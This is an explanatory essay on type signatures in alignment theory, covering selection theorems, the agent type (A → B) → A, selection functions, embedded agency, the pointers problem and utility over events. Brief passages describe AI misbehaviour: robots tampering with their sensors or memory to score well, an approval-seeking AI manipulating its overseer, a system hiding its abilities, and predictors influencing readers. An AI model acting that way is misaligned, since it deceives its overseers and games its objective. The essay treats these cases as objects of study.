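# Type signatures as a tool for alignment theory

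## What a type signature is, and what it means to ask for one of an agent

In programming, a type signature specifies the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want of them, also use the term for things that nobody wrote as a program, such as human values, the goals of a trained neural network, or an agent as a whole. Most of this work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums. Contributors include John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

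An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions based on what they would bring about. A *utility function* assigns a number to each thing an agent may prefer, with higher numbers for better things. An agent's *world model* is whatever inside it predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model infers but never observes directly, such as another person's happiness. Asking for the type of any of these means asking, at a minimum, what its inputs and outputs are.

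### Types, functions and arrows

A type is a kind of value, and it determines what one can sensibly do with that value. *Fixed-Size Data*, the opening part of the textbook *How to Design Programs*, introduces beginners to four types: numbers, text (which programmers call "strings"), images, and the truth values true and false. A function is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. "Add 3" turns a number into a number, so its type signature is number → number. "Count the letters" turns text into a number, so its signature is text → number. Both examples come from *What are "type signatures"?*, an explainer on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info.

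A type error is the mistake of giving a function an input of a kind it does not accept. The textbook's letter-counting function, applied to the number 42, produces an error message instead of an answer. If 42 is first converted into the text "42", the function returns 2. Some languages make finer distinctions. In OCaml, the language used in Princeton's course notes *Type Checking*, even 2.0 + 3.0 fails, because the plus sign accepts only whole numbers and 2.0 belongs to a separate type for decimals. Whenever f has type A → B and x has type A, f applied to x has type B. This rule does not depend on how f works internally, which is why *Type Checking* calls a type an "interface". Someone fitting two pieces of a program together can check the fit from their types alone.

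Functions are values too, so they have types and can be used as inputs. A higher-order function takes another function as its input. For example, "value at zero" takes any function from numbers to numbers and returns that function's output at 0. It returns 3 for "add 3" and 0 for "multiply by 2". Its signature is (number → number) → number.

The parentheses matter because arrows group to the right by convention. Without them, number → number → number means number → (number → number), the type of a function that takes one number and returns a function that takes another. Addition fits this type. Given 3, it returns a function that adds 3. The Princeton notes include a function of type text → number → character that picks a letter out of a text. Applied to "Dave", it returns a function from positions to letters, which returns "e" when applied to 3 (counting starts at 0).

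*Function types* (Milewski, 2015), a chapter of an online book on category theory for programmers, shows that functions of type A → B → C match one to one with functions that take a pair (A, B) and return a C. Programmers call the conversion currying. So it makes no difference whether a theorist gives an agent two inputs in sequence or as a pair, but moving the parentheses to the left, as in (A → B) → C, changes the claim. The type (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes, has this form, and *riffing on the agent type* (2022) credits it to Garrabrant as a first approximation to agency.

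### How much a signature leaves open

"Add 3", "multiply by 2" and "subtract 17" share the type number → number but have little else in common. Infinitely many functions have this type. If A and B are finite types with |A| and |B| values, there are |B|^|A| functions from A to B, because a function can assign any of the |B| outputs to each of the |A| inputs independently.

Milewski works this out for a character type with 256 values. A function from characters to truth values, such as "is this a capital letter?", amounts to a table of 256 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2^256 such functions, or roughly 10^77. A function from truth values to characters needs a table of only two entries, so there are 256^2, or 65,536.

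The number of possible functions grows much faster for higher-order types. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and three possible outcomes. There are 3^2 = 9 ways to assign an outcome to each action, and 2^9 = 512 rules for choosing an action in each of those nine cases. With ten actions and ten outcomes, the number of rules has ten billion digits. Someone who learns that a system has this type knows the form of its rule but almost nothing about which rule it is.

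Some signatures do exclude a great deal, and some exclude every possible function. Suppose a function must work for any two types A and B, accept either an A or a B, and always return an A. Nobody can write it, as Milewski notes, because when the input is a B there is nothing to make an A from.

A signature also doesn't specify what the values mean. In *Fixed-Size Data*, the number 42 may stand for a temperature, a distance in pixels from the top of the screen, or the length of a text. The programmer has to decide which, and the book recommends recording the decision in a comment, for example that a temperature is a number representing degrees Celsius. In the book's teaching language, the signature is itself a comment for human readers, which the computer ignores.

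### Wentworth's three questions

Some alignment researchers use types just to make conversations more precise. The *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which Demski posted in 2019, offers local research groups advice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. The guide suggests that when one person is trying to explain a half-formed idea, the listener should restate it as formally as possible, and that writing down precise data types for the things under discussion can help a lot. This quickly exposes vagueness. For example, two people can argue for an hour about a system's "goal" before noticing that one means a ranking of outcomes and the other means a single outcome.

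In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) built a research program around the question "What is the type signature of an agent?" He defines this type signature as the answers to three questions.

- **Representation.** What data structure represents the agent? That is, what are its high-level components, and what mathematical object (a ranking, a table, a probability distribution) can stand for each?
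- **Interfaces.** What are the inputs and outputs between the components, and between the agent and its environment?
- **Embedding.** How does this abstract description relate to the low-level system that implements the agent, such as a brain or a computer chip?

His worked example is the coherence theorems, a family of results about betting. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorems show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The representation is therefore a utility function and a probability distribution. At the interfaces, both components take in the outcomes of bets, which the set-up specifies in advance. Observations come in from the environment and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard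 formula for updating on evidence, and actions go out. The embedding is minimal, because the agent may interact with the world only through the bets, and because the equivalence is one of behaviour, so no part of the machinery has to store a utility. Wentworth thinks that neither the assumptions nor the resulting types are quite right for real agents, but he uses the case because all three answers are easy to identify.

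A programmer would recognize only the question about interfaces. An ordinary signature covers inputs and outputs, and much of its value is that people can ignore the implementation. Two functions of type text → number can store and process their data in different ways. Wentworth's representation question is about what an ordinary signature hides. His embedding question is distantly related to the textbook's comment about degrees Celsius, but there the programmer chose the interpretation and could write it down. Nobody chose one for a brain, and a trained network doesn't come with comments explaining what its internal values represent.

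There is also no compiler, the program that translates code for the machine and, in languages such as OCaml, rejects type errors. If a theorist assigns human values the wrong type, no error message appears. To check the type, someone has to prove that agents of a certain sort must have it, or find the structure in a real system. Wentworth is betting on proofs, particularly selection theorems, his name for results on what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favour. "Type signature" is a slightly misleading name, because he wants something closer to a blueprint with types marked on the connections, plus instructions for locating the blueprint in the physical object.

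Asking for an agent's type signature also assumes that there is an agent to describe. One reviewer, otherwise enthusiastic about the post, objects that some powerful systems, such as language models trained only to predict text, fit the description poorly. The reviewer adds that we can describe a calculator as an agent without understanding it any better. The reviewer would rather study whatever optimization produces and leave open whether it is an agent. Wentworth's list of sub-questions partly answers this objection, since it includes whether a given agent has well-defined goals or a world model at all. But the list is still about agents, and to that extent the objection seems right.

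### Three floor-mopping robots

*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to Wentworth's program, uses a hypothetical example to explain why types should matter for how well an agent does. In the example, someone builds prototype robots to mop and polish floors.

Robot A thinks a bare floor would be cleaner with polish and a polished floor would be cleaner without it, so it applies polish and strips it off indefinitely. Robot B polishes the floor and moves on to the next room. The post traces the difference to the inputs of the robots' goals. B's goal is a utility function on states of the room, with the type state → number. A's goal takes the current state as an extra input and returns a utility function for the time being, so one can write its type as state → (state → number). A commenter described A slightly differently, as mapping each state of the room directly to an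 action or a preferred next state, with no number that it acts to increase. Another wondered whether one may assume a separate "goal component" at all.

On either description, B is safe from the loop, because if it changes the room only when the change raises its number, no series of changes can return the room to where it began. A's type allows the loop but doesn't require it. If there are just two states, polished and bare, and A strictly prefers one of them in each state, it has four possible goals: always prefer polished, always prefer bare, prefer whichever state the floor is in, or prefer whichever state it is not in. Only the last one loops, so the post's remark that a type can "make or break" an agent is a bit strong for this case. B's type contains no looping goals, so even a careless designer cannot pick one.

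A has a second fault. If someone holds a photograph of a different room up to its camera, A behaves as though it were in that room, because its world model contains little more than the current camera image, an array of pixels. B remembers its surroundings and treats the state of the room as a latent variable, which it infers from what the camera has shown so far. When shown the photograph, B concludes that something is blocking its view and moves to see past it. A programmer's type checker would not catch A's fault, because the photograph produces an image like any other and every component receives the kind of input it accepts. The fault is in the embedding. The pixels correspond to whatever is in front of the lens, but A uses them as if they corresponded to the room it is in, so even a flawless plan would be for the wrong room.

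Robot C makes its decisions in English. Its decision-making component outputs text, but its motors need motor commands, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop" and the floor stays dirty. This is a type error in the programmer's sense, except that no error message reports it. Better reasoning would not help C, because it would only produce better sentences. Adding a component of type text → motor command would fix the problem without changing how C decides.

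Whether a type is a good choice therefore depends on where it is used. *Understanding Selection Theorems* acknowledges that A's pixel arrays would represent the world very well for an agent that plays Pac-Man, because a picture of the screen contains everything the agent needs to play.

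## The agent as a function from a model to an action

Garrabrant's 2018 post *(A → B) → A* proposes its title as the type of an agent, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. A function from A to B gives an outcome for every action, so it serves as a model of what each action would lead to. The agent takes this model and returns one action. Garrabrant calls this "the type of agency" and describes it as consequentialism, or doing things on purpose. He warns that the post is sloppy and contains type errors.

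The standard example is argmax, which takes a function from options to numbers and returns an option with the highest number. Given three restaurants and their ratings, argmax returns the best-rated restaurant. Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, has roughly the same type on a small scale. At each step it takes in how small changes to the network's parameters would change its error and returns a small change to the parameters. Garrabrant admits that this example is a stretch. Few people would call gradient descent an agent, so the type may be too broad.

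### Causes and models

So far the arrows have stood for functions, but Garrabrant mainly reads them as causal. On that reading, A happens because it leads to B. Someone takes an umbrella because it keeps them dry, and would leave it at home if it didn't. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he sums this up as "agency is time travel", because the consequence helps cause an action that comes before it.

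Taken literally, the slogan implies causal loops. The introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives the example of chess, where a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences the opponent's next move.

Wentworth removes the loop by redrawing the causal diagram so that the action depends on the agent's *model* of later events, not on the events themselves. His example is an agent that can invest anything from $0 to $1 and receives a payout that depends on the amount. Suppose the payout is twice the investment. The agent does best by investing the full $1, and an observer could describe this behaviour equally well with the fixed rule "invest $1". The two descriptions imply different behaviour if someone sets the payout at $2 whatever the agent does. Under the fixed rule, the investment stays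 at $1, but an agent that consults its model stops investing because it gets the $2 anyway. An observer who sees only the doubled payout therefore can't tell whether the system is an agent or follows a fixed rule.

This test works only if the agent finds out about the change. A commenter asked Wentworth why he didn't distinguish the true model from the agent's beliefs, and he answered that the two are the same for the idealized players of game theory. When they differ, he thinks the description of the system as an agent has failed. That seems too strong, because a person who makes a bad investment based on false information is still acting for a reason.

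The same gap came up in November 2025, when someone used the time-travel slogan in a forum post to warn about power-seeking AI. One commenter replied that a thermostat in a room with an open window runs the heating whether or not the room ever gets warm, so the future temperature can't be what makes the heating run. People think ahead, but they act on their present ideas about the future, which can be wrong. This is a good objection to the slogan, but it doesn't affect the type, because the input A → B can be a belief.

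Garrabrant's solution in the MIRI post is close to Wentworth's. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the physical consequences. But he doubts that Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal diagrams can express this order. The detailed facts about the air in a room fully determine a coarse description such as "the room is warm", so the natural arrow runs from the details to the description, while Garrabrant needs the description to come first.

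### Sixteen possible agents

The smallest interesting case has two actions, left and right, and two outcomes, good and bad. There are four possible models: both actions lead to good, both lead to bad, only left leads to good, or only right does. An agent of type (A → B) → A returns left or right for each of the four, so there are 2^4 = 16 such agents. In the two models where both actions have the same outcome, the choice makes no difference. The other two models divide the agents up like this:

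| Action when only left is good | Action when only right is good | What the agent gets in these two cases | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | good both times | 4 |
| right | left | bad both times | 4 |
| left | left | good once, bad once | 4 |
| right | right | bad once, good once | 4 |

Only four of the sixteen agents get the good outcome whenever their choice matters. Another four get the bad one in those cases just as consistently, as if they preferred it. The remaining eight pick the same action in both cases where the choice matters. Two of these ignore their model entirely. The other six respond to it, but only when both actions lead to the same outcome. For example, one goes right if both actions lead to good and left otherwise.

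The type alone therefore doesn't distinguish goal-seeking agents from others. In this tiny case, half of the agents pursue one outcome or the other, but the share falls quickly as the number of outcomes grows. With two actions and three outcomes, 48 of the 512 possible agents always choose in line with some fixed ranking of the outcomes without ties. With four outcomes, only 384 of 65,536 do, or about 1 in 170. A theory of agency has to add some condition on what the agent prefers and decide what kind of thing the outcomes in B should be.

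### What the type does guarantee

If there are at least two outcomes, every agent of this type must sometimes respond to different models with the same action. With ten actions and two outcomes, there are 2^10 = 1,024 models but only ten possible responses, so at least one action must be the response to 103 or more models.

To cover infinite sets of actions as well, Garrabrant uses Lawvere's fixed point theorem, which generalizes the diagonal argument Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that no two models lead to the same action. Then each action comes from at most one model. We can therefore construct a new model that assigns each such action a different outcome from the one assigned by the model it comes from. The agent must respond to the new model with some action *a*. Since *a* comes from the new model, the new model must assign *a* a different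 outcome from the one it assigns *a*. This is a contradiction, so some two models must lead to the same action.

A commenter on *(A → B) → A* found the theorem "pretty useless", since argmax obviously gives the same answer for many different functions. The result is weak for a single agent, but it does mean that one can't always infer an agent's model from its action.

It is also impossible to write one function of this type that works for all types A and B. If A is the empty type, which has no values, there is still exactly one function from A to B, a table with no rows. The agent would have to take this table and return an action, but no actions exist. Similarly, in logic, where the arrow means "if ... then", A doesn't follow from "if A then B". For example, knowing that an open window would cool the room doesn't prove that the window is open.

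An agent must therefore contain some knowledge of its options. Knowing one action is enough to satisfy the type, but, as another commenter points out, an agent that knows nothing else can only return that action every time. Argmax needs a way to search through the actions and a way to compare outcomes. Neither is part of its input, so both have to be built into the function. The preferences of an agent of type (A → B) → A are therefore inside the function, although they don't appear in the type.

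Garrabrant was interested in information loss because of games. In a two-player game, each player's outcome depends on both actions. Player 2's action determines what each of player 1's actions would lead to, and player 1 uses this model to choose an action. Player 1's action determines player 2's model in the same way, so each player's action depends on the other's. Garrabrant argues that this cycle makes sense only if the agents lose information in a way that prevents contradictions.

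The loss that the theorem guarantees is not enough for that. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Both players use argmax, which maps four models to two actions and so loses plenty of information, but no pair of actions is consistent. If player 2 shows heads, player 1 should show heads, so player 2 should show tails, so player 1 should show tails, so player 2 should show heads again. Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players randomize. The problem also disappears if the players take turns, and a well-developed theory of functions with Garrabrant's type covers that case.

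### Selection functions and games played in turn

Years before Garrabrant's post, Escardó and Oliva's *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* called any function of type (X → R) → X a "selection function". Their later overview, *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, illustrates the idea with a driver choosing a petrol station. X is the set of stations, R is the set of prices, and a function from X to R gives the price at each station. The selection function is minimization, which takes that function and returns the cheapest station. Given hotel prices instead, it returns the cheapest hotel.

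A *quantifier*, in this terminology, has type (X → R) → R. It returns an outcome instead of an option, such as the lowest price instead of the cheapest station. If p gives the prices, ε is a selection function and φ is the matching quantifier, then φ(p) = p(ε(p)). The name comes from logic, where "for all x" and "for some x" each take a function from things to truth values and return a truth value. Some quantifiers have no matching selection function. For example, a quantifier that returns 0 for every p has none, because p might give 1 for every option. A quantifier therefore specifies a goal for each situation, but the agent may not be able to reach it.

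People often know an agent's quantifier better than its selection function. A commenter on *(A → B) → A* notes that one can predict Kasparov will win a chess match without knowing how. Another commenter adds that p(ε(p)) is only the outcome the agent is aiming at. If the true prices are t, the driver pays t(ε(p)), which may be higher.

Escardó and Oliva's main result is about combining selection functions. Suppose that the driver picks the station, but the owner of the stations then picks the fuel. Station 1 has one fuel at 1.50 per litre and another at 1.90, and station 2 has fuels at 1.60 and 1.75. The driver wants the lowest price and the owner the highest. The *product* of their selection functions works backwards:

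1. For each station, apply the owner's selection function to the prices there. The owner would pick the 1.90 fuel at station 1 and the 1.75 fuel at station 2.
2. Apply the driver's selection function to those two results. The driver picks station 2.
3. Return both moves: station 2 and its 1.75 fuel.

A driver who went to the station with the cheapest fuel would end up paying 1.90. Let q(x, y) be the price of fuel y at station x, and let ε and δ be the selection functions of the driver and the owner. If the driver goes to station x, the owner chooses the fuel b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)), where y ↦ q(x, y) is the function that takes y to q(x, y). The driver chooses the station a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x))), and the product returns the pair (a, b(a)).

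The product takes a function from pairs of moves to outcomes and returns a pair of moves, so it is also a selection function, and one can combine it with further rounds in the same way. Escardó and Oliva prove that this gives optimal play for any fixed number of rounds if the goal at each round has a selection function. When each player maximizes their own payoff, the method is what game theorists call backward induction, and the moves form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own move. The two-player cycle doesn't arise, because the owner responds to the driver's actual choice, while the driver responds to a model of the owner. However, the driver needs to know the owner's selection function, which is a demanding requirement outside textbook games.

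When options tie, a selection function may return several acceptable ones, a case studied in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018). The product of such functions doesn't always give a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every position the game could reach. In *Non-deterministic and Stochastic Selection Functions*, Oliva (2025) presented joint work with Escardó that also covers choices involving chance.

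### Separating beliefs from choices

In (A → B) → A, the agent receives a finished model with exactly one outcome for each action. Real agents are uncertain and have to form their own models. A 2022 refinement addresses both problems. It replaces outcomes with probability distributions over outcomes, so a model can give the action "left" a 70% chance of leading to the outcome "good". If ΔB is the type of these distributions, the part of the agent that chooses has type (A → ΔB) → A.

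A separate part of the agent forms its beliefs. It takes in a scoring rule, which uses past observations to grade possible forecasts, and returns a forecast. Its type is ((A → ΔB) → number) → (A → ΔB). This is another selection function, but it selects a whole forecast instead of an action. At each step, the belief part picks a forecast, the choosing part uses that forecast to pick an action, and the outcome joins the observations used for scoring at the next step.

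The pair better describes an agent that learns, but it has drawbacks. Escardó and Oliva's product doesn't apply to it, because one part works with scores and the other with outcomes. The scoring rule comes from a stakeholder outside the agent, so part of the learning happens outside the agent too. The same proposal also includes a version, marked as a failed attempt, that replaces the agent's forecast with the world's true function from actions to outcomes, which nobody can give to a program.

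Both parts have the form (X → R) → X, so the source of the scores, rather than the form, separates a predictor from an agent. If a forecast's score depends only on how well it fits past observations, the scoring doesn't favour forecasts that change the world. If the score also depends on what happens after people read the forecast, the belief part can score higher by influencing them. Researchers who want AI systems that only predict therefore try to keep the effects of a deployed prediction out of training.

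A forum post from March 2026 similarly advises people making plans to imagine possible futures without bias, including unwelcome ones, and to apply their preferences only to the choice at hand. It argues that people otherwise avoid thinking about bad outcomes and are then unprepared for them. The evidence is mostly the author's own observation of people, but the type makes the advice easy to state: preferences belong in the outer function and should not affect the model it takes as input.

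### An agent inside its world

Garrabrant himself raises a more basic objection in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which compares Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to images on a screen. He is outside the game, so he can compare what different button presses would produce. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is part of that world, and she will only make one. Her environment is not "of type 'function'", so passing it to argmax is a type error.

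Emmy only needs a model, so the function from actions to outcomes can exist in her head even if it doesn't exist outside it. But her model must assign outcomes to actions she won't take, and it is unclear where these outcomes should come from. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $5. The probability of a result if she takes the $10 is usually defined as the probability that she takes the $10 and gets that result, divided by the probability that she takes the $10. Both are zero, so the answer is undefined.

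An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent eventually finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

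A type checker would accept this agent. The agent has a model of type A → B, in which taking the $10 leads to $0, and it picks the better action according to that model. The model's prediction for the $10 is absurd, but the agent never takes the $10, so experience never corrects it. The belief-and-choice pair can have the same problem, since it tests each forecast only against the outcome of the action the agent took.

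Garrabrant hopes a better theory of abstraction will help, with a coarse model of the consequences coming before the choice. *Finite Factored Sets*, the sequence he introduced with *Saving Time*, offers an alternative to Pearl's theory but leaves embedded agency to future writing. Wentworth accepts that ideal agents exist only in high-level descriptions that leave out some of the facts, and asks when a physical system fits such a description. Abstraction helps with another of Emmy's limitations, that she is smaller than her world and can't hold a complete model of it, but it doesn't determine what her model should contain for the $10. People faced with the two bills easily take the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open how they do so.

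## What goals and values are functions of

The type (A → B) → A does not specify what the outcomes in B are. If an agent ranks outcomes with a utility function of type B → number, the choice of B limits what the agent can care about. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) draws a sharp boundary between agent and environment, which gives four candidates for B: environment states, observations, internal states such as memories, and actions. Four functions link them. The agent observes (environment state → observation), orients itself (observation → internal state), decides (internal state → action) and executes (action and environment state → next environment state).

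### Several ways to minimize dust

A utility function can take environment states, observations, internal states or actions as its input. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible rates environment states. One that wants a perfect virtual reality rates observations, and one that cares only about inner peace rates internal states. Xu and Hubinger's "twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch, rates actions.

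Suppose someone tells a robot to minimize dust. The floor has 10 units of dust, and the robot can clean, cover its camera or overwrite its memory:

| Action | Dust on the floor | Dust the camera shows | Dust in the robot's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cover the camera | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| overwrite memory | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot's utility function takes the state of the floor as input, the robot cleans. If it takes the camera image, the robot covers the camera, though its own estimate stays at 10 because it remembers doing so. If it takes the robot's memory, the robot overwrites that memory. A robot that rates actions might value sweeping for its own sake and keep sweeping a spotless floor.

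If the camera can't be covered and the only options are cleaning and doing nothing, the first three robots all clean, so a designer who tests them this way will see no difference. Xu and Hubinger argue that it is normal for different goals to produce the same behaviour. Their character Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation, which suggests that she cares about the real world. But she would also refuse if she cared only about observations and gave a very low score to seeing herself enter. They would reject this second explanation because it is more complicated, but her behaviour alone doesn't rule it out.

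An agent's behavior can sometimes show that its utility function isn't just over environment states. If the whole environment is one switch, for example, an agent that always toggles it can't just be rating states, because it would have to prefer both on to off and off to on. But rewarding a robot for low dust readings generally doesn't determine which utility function it ends up with. A commenter on *What is the alignment problem* (2025) similarly doubts that descriptions based only on inputs and outputs will capture what matters for alignment.

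"Environment state" can mean a snapshot or a whole history. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that utility over snapshots can't express everything people care about, while utility over histories is too permissive. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other. The floor robot that forever applies polish and strips it off also maximizes some utility function over histories.

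### Rating the decision rule

A utility function can also take the agent's own decision rule as input. It is then a higher-order function of type (internal state → action) → number. An AI that wants a human overseer's approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer if it picks actions for the approval they bring. If it instead implements the decision rule that the overseer would rate highest, a rule of open manipulation scores badly. However, the overseer can mistake an unsafe rule for a safe one. The score also depends on which situations the agent expects to face, and its rule can affect those. For example, a question-answering system might hide its abilities so that people ask it easier questions.

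Xu and Hubinger also consider agents whose input selects a utility function. For example, a system might watch a person, infer what she wants and pursue it. Its type is observation → (environment state → number). Currying makes this equivalent to (observation, environment state) → number, the type of an agent that cares about both its observations and the environment state. The first agent sounds much safer, because an agent that cares about its observations may tamper with them, but their types don't distinguish them. Xu and Hubinger say they are still confused about what this implies.

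In one of their examples, Alice has a utility function over the three-dimensional states in her world model, then learns that the world has four dimensions. Her function doesn't accept four-dimensional states, so applying it to one gives a type error, not infinite utility, and she has to work out what she should value now.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth thinks human values are always in this position. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he asks what the inputs to a person's values could be. They can't be sense data, because people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. They don't seem to be complete physical states of the world either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also aren't the person's own estimates, because someone who wants her missing brother to be happy doesn't just want to believe that he is.

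Wentworth concludes that a person's goals and values are functions of latent variables in the person's world model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. He models the person as a standard Bayesian agent that picks actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function of these variables. The agent never has to compute its total utility. If utility is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the agent only has to compare values of f(X₃). A person can therefore value the happiness of strangers without thinking about them. For the same reason, her choices are no evidence of how much she values things she can't affect.

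A latent variable may not match anything outside the model. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, her utility function accepts an input such as "the ghosts are happy", but no arrangement of atoms is an input of that kind, so Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error. Applying her values to the real world requires another function, of type world → latent variables. Composing it with her utility function would give world → number. The pointers problem is to find that function, or to establish that some variables have none. Wentworth expects the function to exist for trees, because trees are a repeating pattern that a very different mind could also recognize.

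Without it, an AI that tries to help a person must either adopt her world model, and inherit her mistakes, or use a better model, in which the things she values may not appear. Learning from her judgements doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They give low ranks to the worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news.

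Demski later considered a more realistic case. People treat depression as a single hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that models each symptom separately might have no variable called "depression". Demski suggests that it should use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. A patient can trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of her depression over her own, even if she couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. The AI shouldn't convince people that depression has been cured, or go back to their cruder model.

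He also gave a harder version of the ghost example. Suppose that a person's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all involve the happiness of ancestral ghosts. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she will end up with some set of beliefs, but she may not trust them to reflect what she really values. Alex Turner, who thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions, replied that most of these influences don't take ghosts as an input, so the urge to protect one's family, for example, would continue. Turner seems right about most people, so losing one variable needn't be a catastrophe. But his reply doesn't explain what an AI should do about the values that did depend on that variable.

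Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that a person's world model isn't fixed. Her proposal uses a rough model with states S₀ and a utility function S₀ → number. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has its own states S and an interpretation function S → S₀, which must be consistent with how both models behave. Composing the two functions gives S → number, so one utility function works for every hypothesis. This is close to the function that Wentworth lacks. But the rough model never changes, so it has to be loose enough from the start to fit whatever the agent might discover. The proposal therefore works better for a person who learns what trees are made of than for one who learns that ghosts don't exist when every state in their rough model includes ghosts.

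### Events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski rejects the usual input to a utility function, a complete physical world. He doesn't use the phrase "type signature", but he asks what utility is a function of. He argues against the view that it is a computable function from complete physical worlds to numbers. In a later exchange with Turner, he summed up his complaint by saying that people aren't committed to any particular low-level description of the universe that could serve as the input.

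His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, the agent assigns a probability P and a value V to *events*, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "the cat is happy". One can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but complete worlds needn't exist. The values have to satisfy an averaging rule. For any events E and A,

V(E) = [P(E and A) · V(E and A) + P(E and not A) · V(E and not A)] / P(E).

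The value of a picnic, for example, is the average of its value with rain and its value without rain, weighted by how likely each is given the picnic. Utility and expected utility are then the same function, of type event → number.

Demski illustrates the advantage with a button. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Each world is an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for each day with one. No program can compute the utility of every such string. However many zeros a program has read, a 1 could still follow, so it never returns an answer for the string of all zeros.

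An agent that assigns values to events needs only probabilities. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 chance of pressing on day 1, a 1/4 chance of first pressing later and a 1/4 chance of never pressing. Pressing on any day has a value of 10, and never pressing has a value of −10. If E is "no press on day 1", then V(E) = [1/4 · 10 + 1/4 · (−10)] / (1/2) = 0. This is less than the value of pressing on day 1, so the agent presses.

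Kosoy isn't convinced, because moving from worlds to events helps only with suitable beliefs. Suppose that someone picks a program at random, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. Anyone can find out whether the button gets pressed on day *n* by running the program for *n* steps. But the probability that the button *ever* gets pressed is Ω, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The value of the situation is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities in the first place.

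Kosoy agrees that physical worlds are a bad input for human values, but finds only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Demski would still have to specify the language of the events and how observations change their values. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping utility functions, though it has restrictions of its own. Demski has since said that he combined three separate points: beliefs can apply directly to events, so can utilities, and uncomputable utilities then look less strange. Kosoy's example weakens only the third. The first two make it easier to describe what a person values, but an AI that thinks in terms of different events would still need that description translated into its own terms.

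### One number or several

Wentworth thinks the standard type, world state → number, also has the wrong output. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he describes an agent that likes pizza toppings but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent between them, because a small bonus wouldn't make it switch. No single utility function describes this agent, but a committee of two does. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushroom, and each vetoes any change that lowers its own score. The output is therefore a pair of numbers, which is (0, 0) for a plain pizza, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both toppings.

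With finitely many options, a committee of this sort can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The type becomes option → (number, …, number), with one number per member. Wentworth's main real-world example is markets, which are hard to exploit. But who holds the wealth depends on past trades, so the market as a whole needn't have a utility function.

A commenter objected that this isn't what people mean by a mind with parts, since a mind could have gaps in its preferences without containing any subagents. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution would find committee-like designs more easily. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a different reason to doubt that a single number can represent an agent's values: some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

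Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell present an argument that he credits to Nate Soares of MIRI. Suppose that two people share a pizza and value the toppings like this:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to waive these vetoes at random, with probabilities that leave the overall frequency of anchovy unchanged. If this moves 10% of cases from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni, then overall pepperoni replaces mushroom in 10% of cases, and both gain 0.1 utility on average. The committee has a reason to keep making such deals until none remain, at which point it behaves like a single utility maximizer.

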